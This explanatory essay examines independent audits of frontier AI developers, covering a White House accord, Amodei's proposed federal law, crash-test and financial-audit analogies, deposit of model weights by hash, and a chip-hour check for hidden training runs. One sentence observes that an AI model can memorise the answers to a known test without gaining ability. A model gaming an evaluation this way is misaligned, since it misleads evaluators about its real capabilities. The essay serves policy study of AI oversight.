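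In September, six companies signed a White House accord, a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its terms as an instruction to "police yourselves". Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering making the accord legally binding. Unless it does, a company can break its promise to admit auditors without breaking the law.

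### Amodei's proposal and the charge of regulatory capture

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined a federal law in November built on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, limits on AI that improves itself, and a slower pace at the frontier. Deutscher (2026), in *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic's internal safety efforts*, gives some of the details. Companies would have to assess the risks each time they began developing a model or wanted to use one internally. A federal agency or a government-licensed organisation would act as the outside auditor and simulate cyberattacks to see whether anyone could steal the model's weights. The government could also block a model whose safeguards were inadequate for its abilities.

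The plan proposes more outside scrutiny than Anthropic's earlier framework, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which would have required at least one qualified evaluator to publish a review of a developer's tests and risk reports. In September, Amodei acknowledged the limits of Anthropic's own reports: "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*). Evaluators with employee-like access can look for what a report omits.

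Anthropic can currently end METR's access at any time, and a law requiring access would prevent that. The law would also have to specify what embedded evaluators may publish, because METR's report was heavily redacted even though METR had access.

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a powerful company shapes regulation to suit itself. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quotes his argument that the rules impose "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" but would not work for the many small custom models that businesses use.

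Whether the cost argument holds depends on the company's revenue. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with great uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and the higher levels several million dollars a year. A $1 million audit would take 0.2% of a company's revenue of $500 million, but 20% of a start-up's revenue of $5 million. A revenue threshold like California's would exempt the start-up but leave a gap in audit coverage, because small models can be dangerous too, especially if anyone can download them and remove the safeguards.

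What developers have asked for alongside audits is better evidence for the charge. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) judged that a leaked draft bill by Anthropic was not clearly better than no bill, because it would have overridden so much state law. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) found a similar imbalance in a framework from OpenAI, which specified how state law would be overridden in far more detail than the methods of measurement or the institutions that would carry out assessments. Overriding state law while leaving assessment vague would benefit a company that wanted weak oversight.

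Amodei's November outline is less open to this objection. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes him as wanting federal law to be "a floor rather than a ceiling", with states free to go further in most areas. Anthropic may still benefit. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that it is currently winning the race, and a delay for every company helps protect the leader. That is a reason to keep Anthropic from writing the details, such as who qualifies for a licence, but not a reason to reject outside audits.

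Terry (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that the proposals were poorly received outside Anthropic, although OpenAI's leaders also called for developers to demonstrate their safeguards before crossing new capability thresholds. As of early December, the proposals had not led to any new law.

### Buying the car and asking the bank

Supporters of outside testing often point to crash ratings and financial audits, which both show that companies can tolerate independent scrutiny. Euro NCAP has published crash ratings for new cars since 1997. Manufacturers at first complained that its tests were too severe for any car to earn the top rating, but a Volvo earned it within five months. Taking part is voluntary, and manufacturers cooperate because good ratings help them sell cars.

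Unlike an AI evaluator, a crash tester can buy the product it tests, so the manufacturer can't decide how long the tester keeps the car and has no contract that lets it block the result. The tester can also publish its methods in advance, because a company that strengthens its cars to pass a known crash test makes them safer in that kind of crash. An AI model can memorise the answers to a known test without gaining any ability.

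An evaluator can buy access to a model only after its release, so before then the developer chooses which version to provide for testing. A law could remove that choice by requiring the developer to deposit its final model with a trusted third party some weeks before launch. Evaluators would test the deposited copy, and the developer could release only a model with the same hash. If the developer made a late change, it would have to deposit the model again and allow time for at least a short retest. The requirement would delay urgent fixes and create another place from which someone could steal the weights, so it would suit major releases better than routine updates.

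Accountants have a different advantage in that they can check a company's claimed bank balance with the bank, which keeps its own records and has little reason to lie for a customer. The auditor of Wirecard, a German payments company, relied for years on documents from an intermediary instead of getting confirmation directly from the bank. Wirecard collapsed in 2020 after €1.9 billion of its supposed cash turned out not to exist.

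For some claims about AI, a cloud provider could serve the bank's role. Suppose a developer states that it has trained no model stronger than the one it submitted. The developer rents 100,000 chips for 90 days, so the provider's invoices show 216 million chip-hours. If the developer's own logs account for only 195 million, 21 million are missing. That is enough to hide a training run on 20,000 chips for 40 days, which takes about 19 million. The auditor could then ask how the missing chip-hours were used, though idle or broken chips might explain the difference.

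This check is weaker if the developer owns its data centres, as Google does, because the developer is then its own provider. A provider's invoices also can't show what happened during a training run. No outside party holds a record of whether the developer penalised the model for its reasoning or trained it on an evaluator's questions. To check those claims, an auditor has to rely on internal records that would be hard to falsify consistently, such as dated changes to the training code, and on staff who remember making those changes.

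A law on testing AI models could be based on the approval of aircraft, but before the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, the American regulator had left much of the certification work to Boeing. Brundage and colleagues conclude that self-certification creates dangerous conflicts of interest. A legal duty to test AI models would create the same conflicts if regulators mostly accepted the developer's own results.

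### Secrets, scarce auditors and who pays them

Security is the most serious practical objection. An auditor at the higher levels would see the weights, the training data and the weak points of the safeguards, and a leak could do more harm than the audit prevented. Companies already manage similar risks in mergers, where "clean teams" read a rival's secrets but take no part in commercial decisions that could exploit them. Secure hardware could also help, but Brundage and colleagues note that a trial involving Anthropic and UK AISI covered only small systems not in commercial use.

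Much of the recent conflict is over who may read the findings. Brundage and colleagues propose giving the full report to the company's board and executives, and in some cases to regulators, and giving the public a shorter or redacted version. If a law named the recipients in advance, a parliamentary committee would not have to ask the company for a copy, as Byrne had to ask Anthropic.

The shortage of auditors is harder to fix quickly. METR's work at Anthropic took the equivalent of two and a half people for eleven weeks, or about 28 person-weeks. If an audit needed that much effort for each of the four risk areas in the AVERI-led paper (misuse, unintended behaviour, information security and social harms), auditing six companies would take about 660 person-weeks a year, or roughly 14 full-time staff. That headcount is manageable, but few people know enough about, for example, both biological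 weapons and language models, and many of those who do have recently worked for a developer.

Strict independence rules would further shrink the group of competent auditors. Brundage and colleagues want waiting periods for people who move between developers and auditors. They also suggest that a lead auditor hire specialists from several organisations, and propose accrediting auditors by specialty. If a law required audits before enough competent auditors existed, companies could satisfy it with superficial work. Illinois's 2028 start date leaves some time to train auditors, and starting with the few largest developers would keep demand small.

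Auditors might also be lenient with the companies that pay them, as Arthur Andersen was with Enron. Brundage and colleagues would require auditors to draw their income from a range of sources for AAL-2, and to be paid by someone other than the audited company for AAL-3. They also want a public body to inspect auditors and withdraw accreditation from careless ones. The United States created such a body for accountants in 2002. Conflicts of interest persist in financial auditing, so inspection would probably work best alongside a rule that keeps developers from choosing their own auditors.
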